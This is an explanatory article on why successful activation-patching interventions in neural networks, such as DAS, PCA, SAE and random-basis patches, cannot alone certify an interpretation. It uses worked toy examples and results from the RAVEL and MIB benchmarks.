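# Why successful activation interventions cannot by themselves certify an interpretation

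## What does changing an activation show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Nobody writes down the computation that training produces, so researchers have to recover it from the numbers inside the network. One of their main tools is activation patching, also known as the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes. Anyone with a theory of what those numbers represent can predict the change, and a correct prediction seems to support the theory. Researchers disagree about how much support it gives, because they can also make correct predictions from ways of dividing up a network that nobody would offer as an explanation.

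An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and position for one input. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through 12 layers. Between layers it holds 768 numbers for each token, which together define a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one, and the projection of an activation onto it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A subspace contains every point that can be reached by combining a few directions, just as two different directions along a tabletop define a plane. In this literature, a "neuron" often means one of the 768 entries, which corresponds to a direction along a coordinate axis. Researchers also study directions other than single neurons because a good deal of evidence suggests that networks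 store properties along directions that involve many neurons.

### A patching experiment, step by step

The standard example is a small grammatical task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. A simple algorithm gets there: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Over 100,000 such sentences the network scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The usual measure is the logit difference, the network's raw score for Mary minus its raw score for John, which averaged 3.56. (A difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1.)

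Patching requires a second sentence. The sentence under study is the base input, and the second sentence, the source input, is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John.

1. Run the network on the source and save its activation at one site, say after layer 8 at the final word "to".
2. Run it on the base and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite the activation at that site with the saved one and let the later layers compute from there.
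4. See how far the output has moved from Mary towards John.

The source prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. The source above changes both who the indirect object is and where that name appears. A narrower source, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", changes only the order of the names, so the correct answer is still Mary.

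Patching in the activation from the reordered sentence can still change the answer. Wang and colleagues had found attention heads (components that move information between token positions) in layers 7 and 8 whose output steers later heads away from the repeated name. That output mostly encodes whether to avoid the first name or the second, so when it is carried over from the reordered sentence, it steers later heads away from the correct name instead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched the entire activation after layer 8 at the last word. The network switched to the repeated name in 54.8% of cases, and the logit difference fell by an average of 123.6% of its starting value, which took it past zero to favour the wrong answer. Neither sentence ordinarily produces John, so the result is hard to explain unless information about position at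 that site helps to settle the answer.

### Patching part of an activation

Replacing the entire activation is whole-state patching, and it requires no view about what the activation is made of. To test a theory about one part of it, the researcher replaces only the portion that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the two activations and $P$ is the projection onto the subspace. The formula takes the difference between source and base, keeps only the part inside the subspace, and adds that to the base. For a single direction $v$, the added term is $(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$. If the subspace is the whole space, the formula returns $h_{\text{source}}$.

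Suppose an activation had two entries, with base (1, 2) and source (4, 6). Patching along the first axis gives (4, 2), while patching along the diagonal between the axes gives (4.5, 5.5). Both results are mixtures that neither input produced, and they differ because the researcher chose a different direction. A decomposition makes this choice systematic by writing every activation as a sum of parts. The researcher then patches some parts and leaves the others alone. Four kinds of decomposition matter here.

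*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a collection of activations varies most. The first component captures as much variation as one direction can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Elman applied PCA to a recurrent network in 1991 to follow the network's state from word to word. PCA depends only on the activations, not on what the network does with them.

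A *random basis* is a complete set of orthogonal directions that the researcher draws at random, without looking at the network or its data. Any activation is exactly the sum of its projections onto these directions. Random directions are a useful control because nobody believes they are the network's own concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller model trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. It approximates an activation as $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary directions and most coefficients $f_i$ are zero. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, so its directions overlap, and researchers patch an entry by swapping its coefficient $f_i$ instead of projecting. They hope each entry corresponds to one recognisable concept.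 By mid-2024 researchers were extracting such dictionaries from models with billions of parameters.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which starts with a proposed algorithm. The method rotates the activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them with the source's values, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay frozen. In terms of the formula, DAS learns $P$.

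A toy network in the same paper shows why a rotation can be necessary. The network computes logical AND on two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. If the network implements an algorithm that stores the first input in its own variable, then swapping in that variable's value from the source input (1, 1) should change the answer for the base input (0, 1) to true. Swapping the first hidden neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still false, because the variable is spread across both neurons. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating back gives 1.88, which is true.

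PCA, SAEs and random bases don't take the algorithm under test into account, so someone still has to choose which parts to patch. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make this choice for PCA and SAEs by training a mask to select the parts that best reproduce the algorithm's predictions. Every method therefore gets some help from the hypothesis it is supposed to test, which makes the comparison with DAS less uneven than it sounds.

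The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of base and source sentences. For each pair, she works out what the algorithm would answer with the variable swapped, then patches the network and compares its answer. If 85 answers match, the IIA is 0.85. This is less impressive if only two answers are possible, because guessing would then score about 0.50. IIA can also understate a patch's effect. A patch that halves the logit difference every time but never changes the name the network outputs scores zero on the pairs where the algorithm predicts a change. This is one reason Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference as their main measure.

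### Why researchers intervene at all

The main alternative is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from an activation. If a probe can predict from an activation whether a sentence is plural, the activation contains that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that this does not show whether the network uses the information.

A probe's accuracy on an activation can be a poor guide to whether changing that activation affects the model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image network they had trained to count shapes. The network computes its answer from one summary position. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from that position with over 90% accuracy, but patching the activation there changed the answer only in the final layers. At the positions of the shapes themselves,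 middle-layer probes recovered the count poorly, yet moving one shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A researcher who relied only on the probes would have been wrong about the effect of both kinds of position. The study used one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that such mismatches occur but not how often they occur elsewhere.

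Neural networks are also unusually good subjects for intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly. Patching has an advantage over cruder edits such as setting an activation to zero, at least when it replaces a whole component, because the new value is one the component computes for some input. None of the criticisms of patching justifies going back to probes alone.

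### Three claims, and what it takes to certify them

Researchers cite successful patches in support of three claims of very different strength:

- **The site claim:** the activation at this layer and position affects the output.
- **The variable claim:** this subspace of the activation carries a given variable, such as whether the repeated name came first.
- **The parts claim:** this decomposition lists the parts that the network itself uses, so that the network really computes with these directions or dictionary entries and not with some other set.

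A result *certifies* an interpretation only if no rival account of the mechanism would have produced the same result. This bar is deliberately high, and evidence that falls short of it can still be useful. Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* with the slogan "Validation is not identification". A good score shows that a description is consistent with the network, but concluding that the description is the right one requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu found no section setting out those assumptions in any of the ten papers they hand-picked.

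The site claim comes closest to passing. The base run and the patched run are identical except for the replacement, so if the output changes, the replacement changed it. This result is established only for the prompts tested, and a failed patch doesn't show that a site plays no role. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disrupting one of them alone won't change it. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads copy the right name only when researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

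A measured effect can also mislead when someone uses it to describe a larger mechanism. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows this with two sites, where A feeds B and the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their activations. Patching A lets B recompute, so in the simplest case the pair moves along a line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves A at its normal value $a_0$. Adding a multiple of $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ to any theory of how the output depends on $a$ and $b$ produces a rival theory. The added term is zero at every state either patch can reach, so both theories fit all the single-site data equally well, but they disagree once both sites change together. In real networks, single-site patches did detect some of the predicted interaction, but patching both sites at once made it more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs on three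 language models. The interaction was small in a direct test of one link in the indirect-object circuit, where changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size.

The variable claim has many more alternatives. A different variable may predict the same outputs, or a different subspace at the same site may do equally well. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a patch can work through a route that the network does not ordinarily use. Even a perfect score can mislead, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues found. They studied BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100%. They then searched inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into two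 pieces, each recording the identity of one word. On their reading, the network had stored the two words side by side, and the subspace that seemed to represent entailment simply contained both. The same check on a network trained to compare pairs of objects found no such split, so the variable claim was better supported there. Because the IIA was perfect or close to it in both cases, it took this second experiment to tell them apart.

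The gap is widest for the parts claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) notes that training an SAE yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but doesn't establish that the set is unique. It also notes that interventions on the set's entries cannot by themselves determine what each entry means. To certify the parts claim, a patch would have to rule out every other division of the activation that leads to the same outputs. But the network's later layers receive only the patched vector, a single list of numbers with no record of the parts the researcher built it from.

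## Why can a decomposition pass just by reconstructing the activation?

If a patch inserts exactly the vector that the source input would have produced, the output is the same as with whole-state patching, however the researcher assembled that vector. A decomposition can therefore pass a patching test simply because its parts add up to that vector.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes this easy to check. Makelov and colleagues designed one that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

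$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input. Unit 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The output does read unit 2, but that unit is zero for every input. Only unit 3 carries $x$ through to the output. (Makelov and colleagues built the example to show that a patch can work through unit 2, which normally does nothing.)

Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. Their states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, and the difference, source minus base, is $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. Patching the whole state raises the output from 1 to 5.

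### Patching every coordinate

Let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be any complete set of orthogonal directions of length one (an orthonormal basis). Patching direction $v_i$ adds $(v_i \cdot \Delta)\,v_i$ to the base state, and these projections add up to $\Delta$, so patching all of them gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (v_i \cdot \Delta)\,v_i = h_{\text{base}} + \Delta = h_{\text{source}}.$$

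The result doesn't depend on which directions the decomposition uses. Principal components, random directions and the network's own neurons all give the source state.

The vectors $r_1 = (-2, 6, 3)/7$, $r_2 = (3, -2, 6)/7$ and $r_3 = (6, 3, -2)/7$ form a basis with no relation to the network. These fractions are simpler than a random draw would usually give, but any other randomly drawn basis would work equally well.

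| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $r_1$ | (0.84, 0.49, 1.24) | 2.22 |
| $r_2$ | (3.20, −1.47, 5.41) | 2.47 |
| $r_3$ | (2.96, 0.98, 0.35) | 2.31 |
| $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the three $r$ directions together gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the basis would get an IIA of 100% on the hypothesis that this layer stores $x$. That hypothesis is true, but the score is no evidence that the network computes with $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$.

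Right angles simplify the argument but aren't required. Mueller and colleagues allow features that come from any invertible function of the activation, including nonlinear ones. The researcher converts both states into features, swaps some of the features, and converts back. If she swaps all of them, she recovers the source state, because an invertible function loses no information. Their benchmark includes this case as its "full vector" baseline, which replaces the whole activation without transforming it.

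### Patching some of the coordinates

Researchers usually patch a subset of directions, which at least gives the test a chance to fail. But a successful result still can't say which axes inside the subset are the right ones. Put the $k$ chosen directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. The projection onto their subspace is $P = VV^\top$. Any other orthonormal basis of the same subspace has the form $VR$, where $R$ is a $k \times k$ rotation or reflection, and

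$$(VR)(VR)^\top = V R R^\top V^\top = VV^\top.$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes subspace patching in the same matrix form, where the basis also enters only through this product. Patching the whole subset can support a claim about a plane, but it can't provide evidence for one pair of axes within that plane over another.

Patching directions separately doesn't always help a researcher choose between decompositions. In the three-unit network, units 1 and 3 span the same plane as the diagonals $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching only unit 3 or only the first diagonal gives 5, while patching only unit 1 or only the second diagonal gives 1. Each pair seems to contain one direction that produces the whole effect and one that has no effect. To choose between the pairs, a researcher needs some further reason, such as a preference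 for sparse parts.

The first diagonal is also what PCA finds. Every state $(x, 0, x)$ lies on the line through $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the first principal component reconstructs every state perfectly. Its patch adds

$$\frac{4 + 4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 0, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (4, 0, 4),$$

which is the entire difference, and the output is 5. Yet half of the component's squared weight lies on unit 1, which the output never reads.

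Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) state in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a subspace contains the difference between source and base for every pair, patching that subspace is equivalent to patching the whole state for each of those pairs. This condition is easy to satisfy when there are few pairs. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of prompts and runs PCA on the 200 activations. Because 200 points vary along at most 199 dimensions, 199 components are enough to contain every difference. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, patching those 199 components would reproduce whole-state patching exactly on those pairs. Testing new pairs would show whether the components also capture the variation in other prompts, but not whether the network treats them as separate parts.

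Concluding that unit 3 is the true part and that PCA got it half wrong assumes that the units are the right axes. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the three-unit network in rotated coordinates. The new version gives the same output for every input, but its hidden units play different roles. Makelov and colleagues grant that the division of roles in this example is artificial, but argue that real networks are different because the rotation would have to mix separate components. The disagreement makes the problem worse for the patching test, because "the network uses unit 3" and "the network uses the diagonal" are rival accounts that both predict an output of 5.

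### How many random directions does it take?

A random direction won't necessarily pass. For a linear output with weights $w$, patching one direction $v$ changes the output by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$. In the example, $w = (0, 2, 1)$, and the three random directions in the table change the output by 1.22, 1.47 and 1.31. These changes add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole state, as they must for any complete basis. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the same sum holds to first order in nonlinear networks.

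The average effect of a random direction follows from the sum. A random basis has no favoured member, so each of its three directions has an expected effect of one third of 4, which moves the output from 1 to 2.33 on average. The argument extends to $k$ random directions out of $d$. The average of the projection $P$ over all random subspaces has to look the same from every angle, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. Since the diagonal entries of $P$ always add up to $k$, that multiple is $k/d$:

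$$\mathbb{E}[P] = \frac{k}{d}\,I, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w \cdot P\Delta] = \frac{k}{d}\,(w \cdot \Delta).$$

The effects of individual random directions can fall far from the average of one third. In three dimensions, they have a standard deviation of about 3.3 around the mean of 1.33. Patching $(1, 2, -2)/3$ lowers the output to 0.11, while patching $(2, 1, 2)/3$ raises it to 8.11, well above what the whole state produces.

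The effects of random directions vary less in high-dimensional spaces. Suppose the output is linear in a 768-dimensional state and the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ is 80 degrees. One random direction then produces 0.13% of the whole-state effect on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8%, so almost every draw has an effect too small for a researcher to notice.

On the indirect-object task, patching the whole state lowered the logit difference by 123.6%. If the output responded linearly, patching ten random directions would lower it by 1.6% on average, and it would take about 620 of the 768 directions to bring the average logit difference to zero. A small set of directions not selected for the task should normally fail, so random directions are a real control when their number is small and fixed in advance.

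Selection can make a subset of arbitrary directions pass. Take another basis unrelated to the network: $(2, -1, 2)/3$, $(2, 2, -1)/3$ and $(-1, 2, 2)/3$. The separate effects are 0, 1.33 and 2.67. A search for the best two keeps the last two and gets exactly 5, while two chosen at random would reach 3.67 on average. The selected pair passes perfectly, though selection has not made its directions more meaningful. A trained mask performs this kind of search over hundreds or thousands of parts, and DAS can also rotate the directions.

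In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) edit activations to change the network's answer, and record how many dictionary entries they changed and how large each edit was. They track both because they consider editing trivial if the researcher changes many features in activations that are dense sums of random features, or replaces the entire vector with the target.

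### When the reconstruction is only approximate

An SAE doesn't return the activation exactly. Write $\hat{h}$ for its reconstruction and $\epsilon = h - \hat{h}$ for what it misses. Let $F(h)$ be some output of the network, such as the logit difference, as a function of the state at this site. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(\hat{h}) - F(h) \approx \nabla F(h) \cdot (\hat{h} - h) = -\nabla F(h) \cdot \epsilon.$$

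The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the state. The terms left out shrink with the square of the error, so they matter little when the reconstruction is close. A close enough reconstruction therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, whether or not its parts mean anything.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence on how well first-order estimates work. They estimated the effects of patching SAE entries and SAE errors in Pythia-70M, a small language model, by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. The estimates were accurate except near the start of the network, where they were too low.

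According to the formula, only the error along the gradient affects the output. Suppose two dictionaries for the three-unit network each have a single entry. Dictionary A contains unit 3 and reconstructs the state as $(0, 0, x)$. Dictionary B contains unit 1 and reconstructs it as $(x, 0, 0)$. Both miss half of the state's squared length, so they get the same reconstruction score. But the gradient is $(0, 2, 1)$ everywhere, so A's error of $(x, 0, 0)$ leaves the output unchanged, while B's error of $(0, 0, x)$ removes the whole answer.

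Large language models can show a similar gap between the size of an error and its importance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along the first principal component, which the SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. Outside that direction, they leave 33.0% of the variance unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance. How much this error hurts the model's predictions depends on the gradient, which a variance score doesn't measure.

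For this reason researchers also feed the reconstruction to the later layers and measure the damage. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) gives a common version of the score:

$$\text{CE recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{rec}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}.$$

CE is cross-entropy, the network's average penalty for predicting the next token badly. The subscripts stand for runs with the activation set to zero, replaced by the reconstruction, and left unchanged. A score of 1 means that cross-entropy is the same with the reconstruction as with the original activation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) likewise feeds only the reconstruction to the rest of the network, without adding back what the SAE missed.

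Such a test can catch a bad dictionary, and it would catch B. But a complete random basis scores exactly 1, because it reconstructs the original activation perfectly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda include a similar test in their 2024 evaluation because a dictionary that does badly on it has failed at something basic. They write that the test measures the dictionary as a whole, not how well it separates any concepts.

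Another response is to change what the SAE learns. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains some SAEs to find features that matter to the network's function, whereas a standard SAE learns only to reconstruct activations at its own layer. If this works, the remaining errors should fall where the gradient is small, as they do for dictionary A, and the score should be a better guide to what the later layers use. The score still can't distinguish two dictionaries whose errors are equally harmless, such as A and the first principal component.

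### What happens when researchers add the error back?

Imperfect reconstructions make it hard to study a network through an SAE, since some of the behaviour disappears as soon as the SAE goes in. Marks and colleagues deal with this by treating the error as one more part of the activation:

$$h = \hat{h} + \epsilon.$$

In their SAEs, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The equation is exact for every input because $\epsilon$ is defined as whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Whatever the dictionary, a network with an SAE inserted this way behaves exactly like the original until someone intervenes on it. Dictionary B passes, since $(x, 0, 0) + (0, 0, x) = (x, 0, x)$. An empty dictionary would also pass, because the error term would equal the entire state.

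Once the researcher patches, everything depends on what she does with the error. If she takes both the dictionary entries and the error from the source, she has performed whole-state patching. If she takes only the entries and leaves the base error in place, the result is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \hat{h}_{\text{source}} + \epsilon_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{source}} - (\epsilon_{\text{source}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}}).$$

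Now the dictionary has to supply the change itself. Dictionary A gives $(0, 0, 5) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Dictionary B gives $(5, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (5, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1, so it fails. This is a much better test, although the first principal component also passes it without an error term.

In practice, a model's performance can depend heavily on the error term. Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects, and measured how much of the model's performance those parts preserved with and without the error terms. Removing the errors in the residual stream (the running activation that passes from layer to layer) severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors in the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage. Part of the behaviour therefore depended on a term that nobody had interpreted.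 *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of the error is predictable from the activation itself, so it is not just random noise.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) show in *Circuit Tracing* how much more closely a replacement can match the original model when its errors are added back. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer language model with a sparse model trained to imitate them. Without the errors added back, their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When they added the errors back for any single prompt and held the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, every activation and output matched exactly.

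Ameisen and colleagues warn that the exact match "does not guarantee" that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but departs from it elsewhere. To test for this, they changed features inside the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the replacement model predicted. The responses mostly agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

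## How well do PCA, single neurons and random directions score?

Copying the whole activation is enough to pass a test that checks only whether the model outputs the source's answer, so such a test can't distinguish between decompositions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that copying everything fails, because a patch must change one fact about a city while leaving other facts about it unchanged. Later benchmarks adopted this test, and much of the evidence on PCA, single neurons and random directions comes from it.

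### Changing the country but not the language

In one example, Paris is the base city and Tokyo is the source. The researcher saves the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in a neutral sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". She then runs the model on sentences about Paris and replaces part of the activation at the last token of "Paris" with the same part of the saved activation. If that part encodes only the country, the patched model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

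*Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the patched model gives the source city's value. *Isolation* is the share of prompts about other attributes on which it keeps the base city's value. The RAVEL score is their plain average:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

If the activation at that token holds everything the model will use about the city, whole-state patching replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's. The country becomes Japan, as it should, but the language also becomes Japanese when it should stay French, so Cause is 1, Isolation is 0 and the score is 0.5. With no intervention, Cause is 0, Isolation is close to 1 because researchers keep only prompts that the model usually answers correctly, and the score is again about 0.5.

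Random directions should also score about 0.5 if nobody selects them for the task. As a simplification, suppose that patching a random fraction $p$ of the activation flips the answer on a fraction $p$ of prompts, whatever the attribute. Then Cause is $p$, Isolation is $1-p$, and their average is 0.5 for every $p$. To score well above 0.5, a patch has to change parts of the activation that affect one attribute more than the others. RAVEL therefore improves on tests that whole-state patching passes automatically. It can't distinguish between rotations inside the chosen subspace, because they leave the patch unchanged.

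Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 entries, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, the average scores were:

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 |
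| DAS | 56.5 |
| DAS trained for both Cause and Isolation | 60.1 |

PCA did slightly worse than whole-state patching, and both scored below the 50% that an untouched model should get. The two scores were probably close because of how the researchers chose components. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components and kept those with large weights. For most attributes, the largest set they tried scored best, and the chosen components overlapped heavily with the leading ones. Patching them moves most of the variation between two cities, so it behaves much like patching the whole state. It is less clear why both scored below 50%. The model may also get information about the city from other tokens, so changing only one token can spoil an answer without producing the source's.

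The average can also give very different patches nearly the same score. The PCA patch for a city's country succeeded on 58.6% of the prompts where it should have changed the answer but preserved only 36.3% of the other answers, for an average of 47.5%. The SAE patch for a city's language averaged 48.4%, but it preserved 91.8% of the other answers and changed the language only 5.0% of the time.

It is also unclear whether any method could reach 100%. Every supervised method in the study had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. The model may not store the two attributes in each pair separately. If so, a low score would be an accurate finding about the network rather than a fault of the method.

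### How a mask selects the parts to patch

The classifier that selected PCA components in 2024 learned which components predict an attribute, but that is a poor guide to what patching them will do. Later comparisons instead select parts by patching them, using a switch for each part and training all the switches together.

Let $f_i$ be the value of part $i$, which could be a neuron, a principal component or an SAE entry. The patched value is a blend:

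$$f_i^{\text{patched}} = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\bigr)\, f_i^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i^{\text{source}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $m_i$ is the trainable setting of the switch, and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during training. Suppose a part has the value 2 on the base and 6 on the source. With $m_i = 2$ and $T = 1$, the switch is 88% open and the patched value is about 5.5. At $T = 0.1$, the switch is almost fully open and the value is about 6. With $m_i = -2$, the value would be about 2.5 at $T = 1$ and about 2 at $T = 0.1$. The blending early in training gives gradient descent a usable signal about whether opening a switch slightly further would help. The falling temperature then forces each switch to end up open or shut.

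Gradient descent adjusts the switches so that the patched model gives the predicted answers, often with a penalty for each open switch. For RAVEL, it matters a lot whether the training examples include answers that should stay the same. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Isolation, and tests it on 3,000 others.

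Testing a mask on new examples shows whether it has memorised its training pairs, but not whether it has found arbitrary directions that have a reliable effect. Among thousands of parts, some will happen to affect the country more than the language, and they will still do so on new prompts.

### Results by task in MIB

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues used masks to compare decompositions on the three city attributes (continent, country and language) and on tasks where the proposed algorithm has intermediate steps.

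In the multiple-choice task, the model reads that a box is brown and must pick the box's colour from four lettered options. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base labels its options A to D with the right one fourth, and the source labels them P to S with the right one second. Swapping the position variable should produce B, the base's second letter, while swapping the letter variable should produce Q, so one whole-state patch can't do both. A harder version uses school science questions, and an addition task tests for a variable that records whether the units digits carry a one.

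The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers. The first number in each cell is for Gemma-2 2B, and the second is for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | Whole state | Mask over neurons | Mask over PCA | Mask over SAE | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | 44 / 46 | 63 / 66 | 52 / 53 | 51 / 58 | 77 / 77 |
| Multiple choice: letter | 61 / 77 | 84 / 86 | 57 / 65 | 73 / 80 | 95 / 94 |
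| Science questions: position | 43 / 47 | 63 / 69 | 64 / 72 | 54 / 55 | 76 / 74 |
| Science questions: letter | 63 / 68 | 82 / 85 | 78 / 84 | 70 / 74 | 88 / 88 |
| Addition: carried one | 29 / 35 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 37 | 32 / 38 | 31 / 54 |
| City: continent | 48 / 53 | 66 / 68 | 63 / 62 | 64 / 64 | 75 / 75 |
| City: country | 49 / 47 | 53 / 53 | 47 / 48 | 49 / 50 | 57 / 58 |
| City: language | 45 / 47 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 53 | 53 / 55 | 62 / 63 |

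DAS came first everywhere except on the carried 1 in Gemma. Masks over SAE entries never beat masks over raw neurons. Masks over principal components beat them only for the position variable in the science questions, by one point in Gemma and three in Llama. Results were similar on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the score is the mean squared error between the logit difference predicted by a simple linear model of the task and the patched network's logit difference, so lower is better. For the identity of the repeated name, the error was 2.08 for DAS, 2.33 for masks over principal components, 2.35 for masks over neurons, and 2.82 for whole-state patching.

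The scores in the city rows overstate how well the methods work, because an unpatched model would score about 50%. It would fail the half of the prompts that ask about the attribute the patch should change, and pass the rest because the benchmark keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. PCA and SAEs gave no useful improvement over that baseline for the country attribute, and DAS gained seven or eight points.

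PCA did worst relative to the other methods on the letter variable of the multiple-choice task, scoring below even whole-state patching. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a smaller model, it averaged 22% on this variable, against 35% for the whole state, 46% for neurons and 86% for DAS. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 training examples were too few to find good components. This explanation is consistent with the geometry, because components fitted to so few activations can reproduce every difference among the training prompts and still miss much of the difference between two new ones. PCA scored close to neurons when it had thousands of science questions to learn from. Its failure in the smaller task is therefore weak evidence that principal components are the wrong parts.

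The layer averages don't show that whole-state patching scored 100% on the letter variable at its best layer in both Gemma and Llama. DAS reached 97% and 100%. At those layers, the state evidently carries the answer and little else that affects the output, so there is nothing to separate. A paper that gave results for only the best layer could therefore report a perfect IIA for this variable without decomposing the state.

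These comparisons are informative because training a subspace to fit a hypothesis doesn't guarantee that it will pass. On the variable for the carried one, every score for Gemma was at chance, and Llama showed only faint signs of success, even with DAS, which can rotate its directions freely. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

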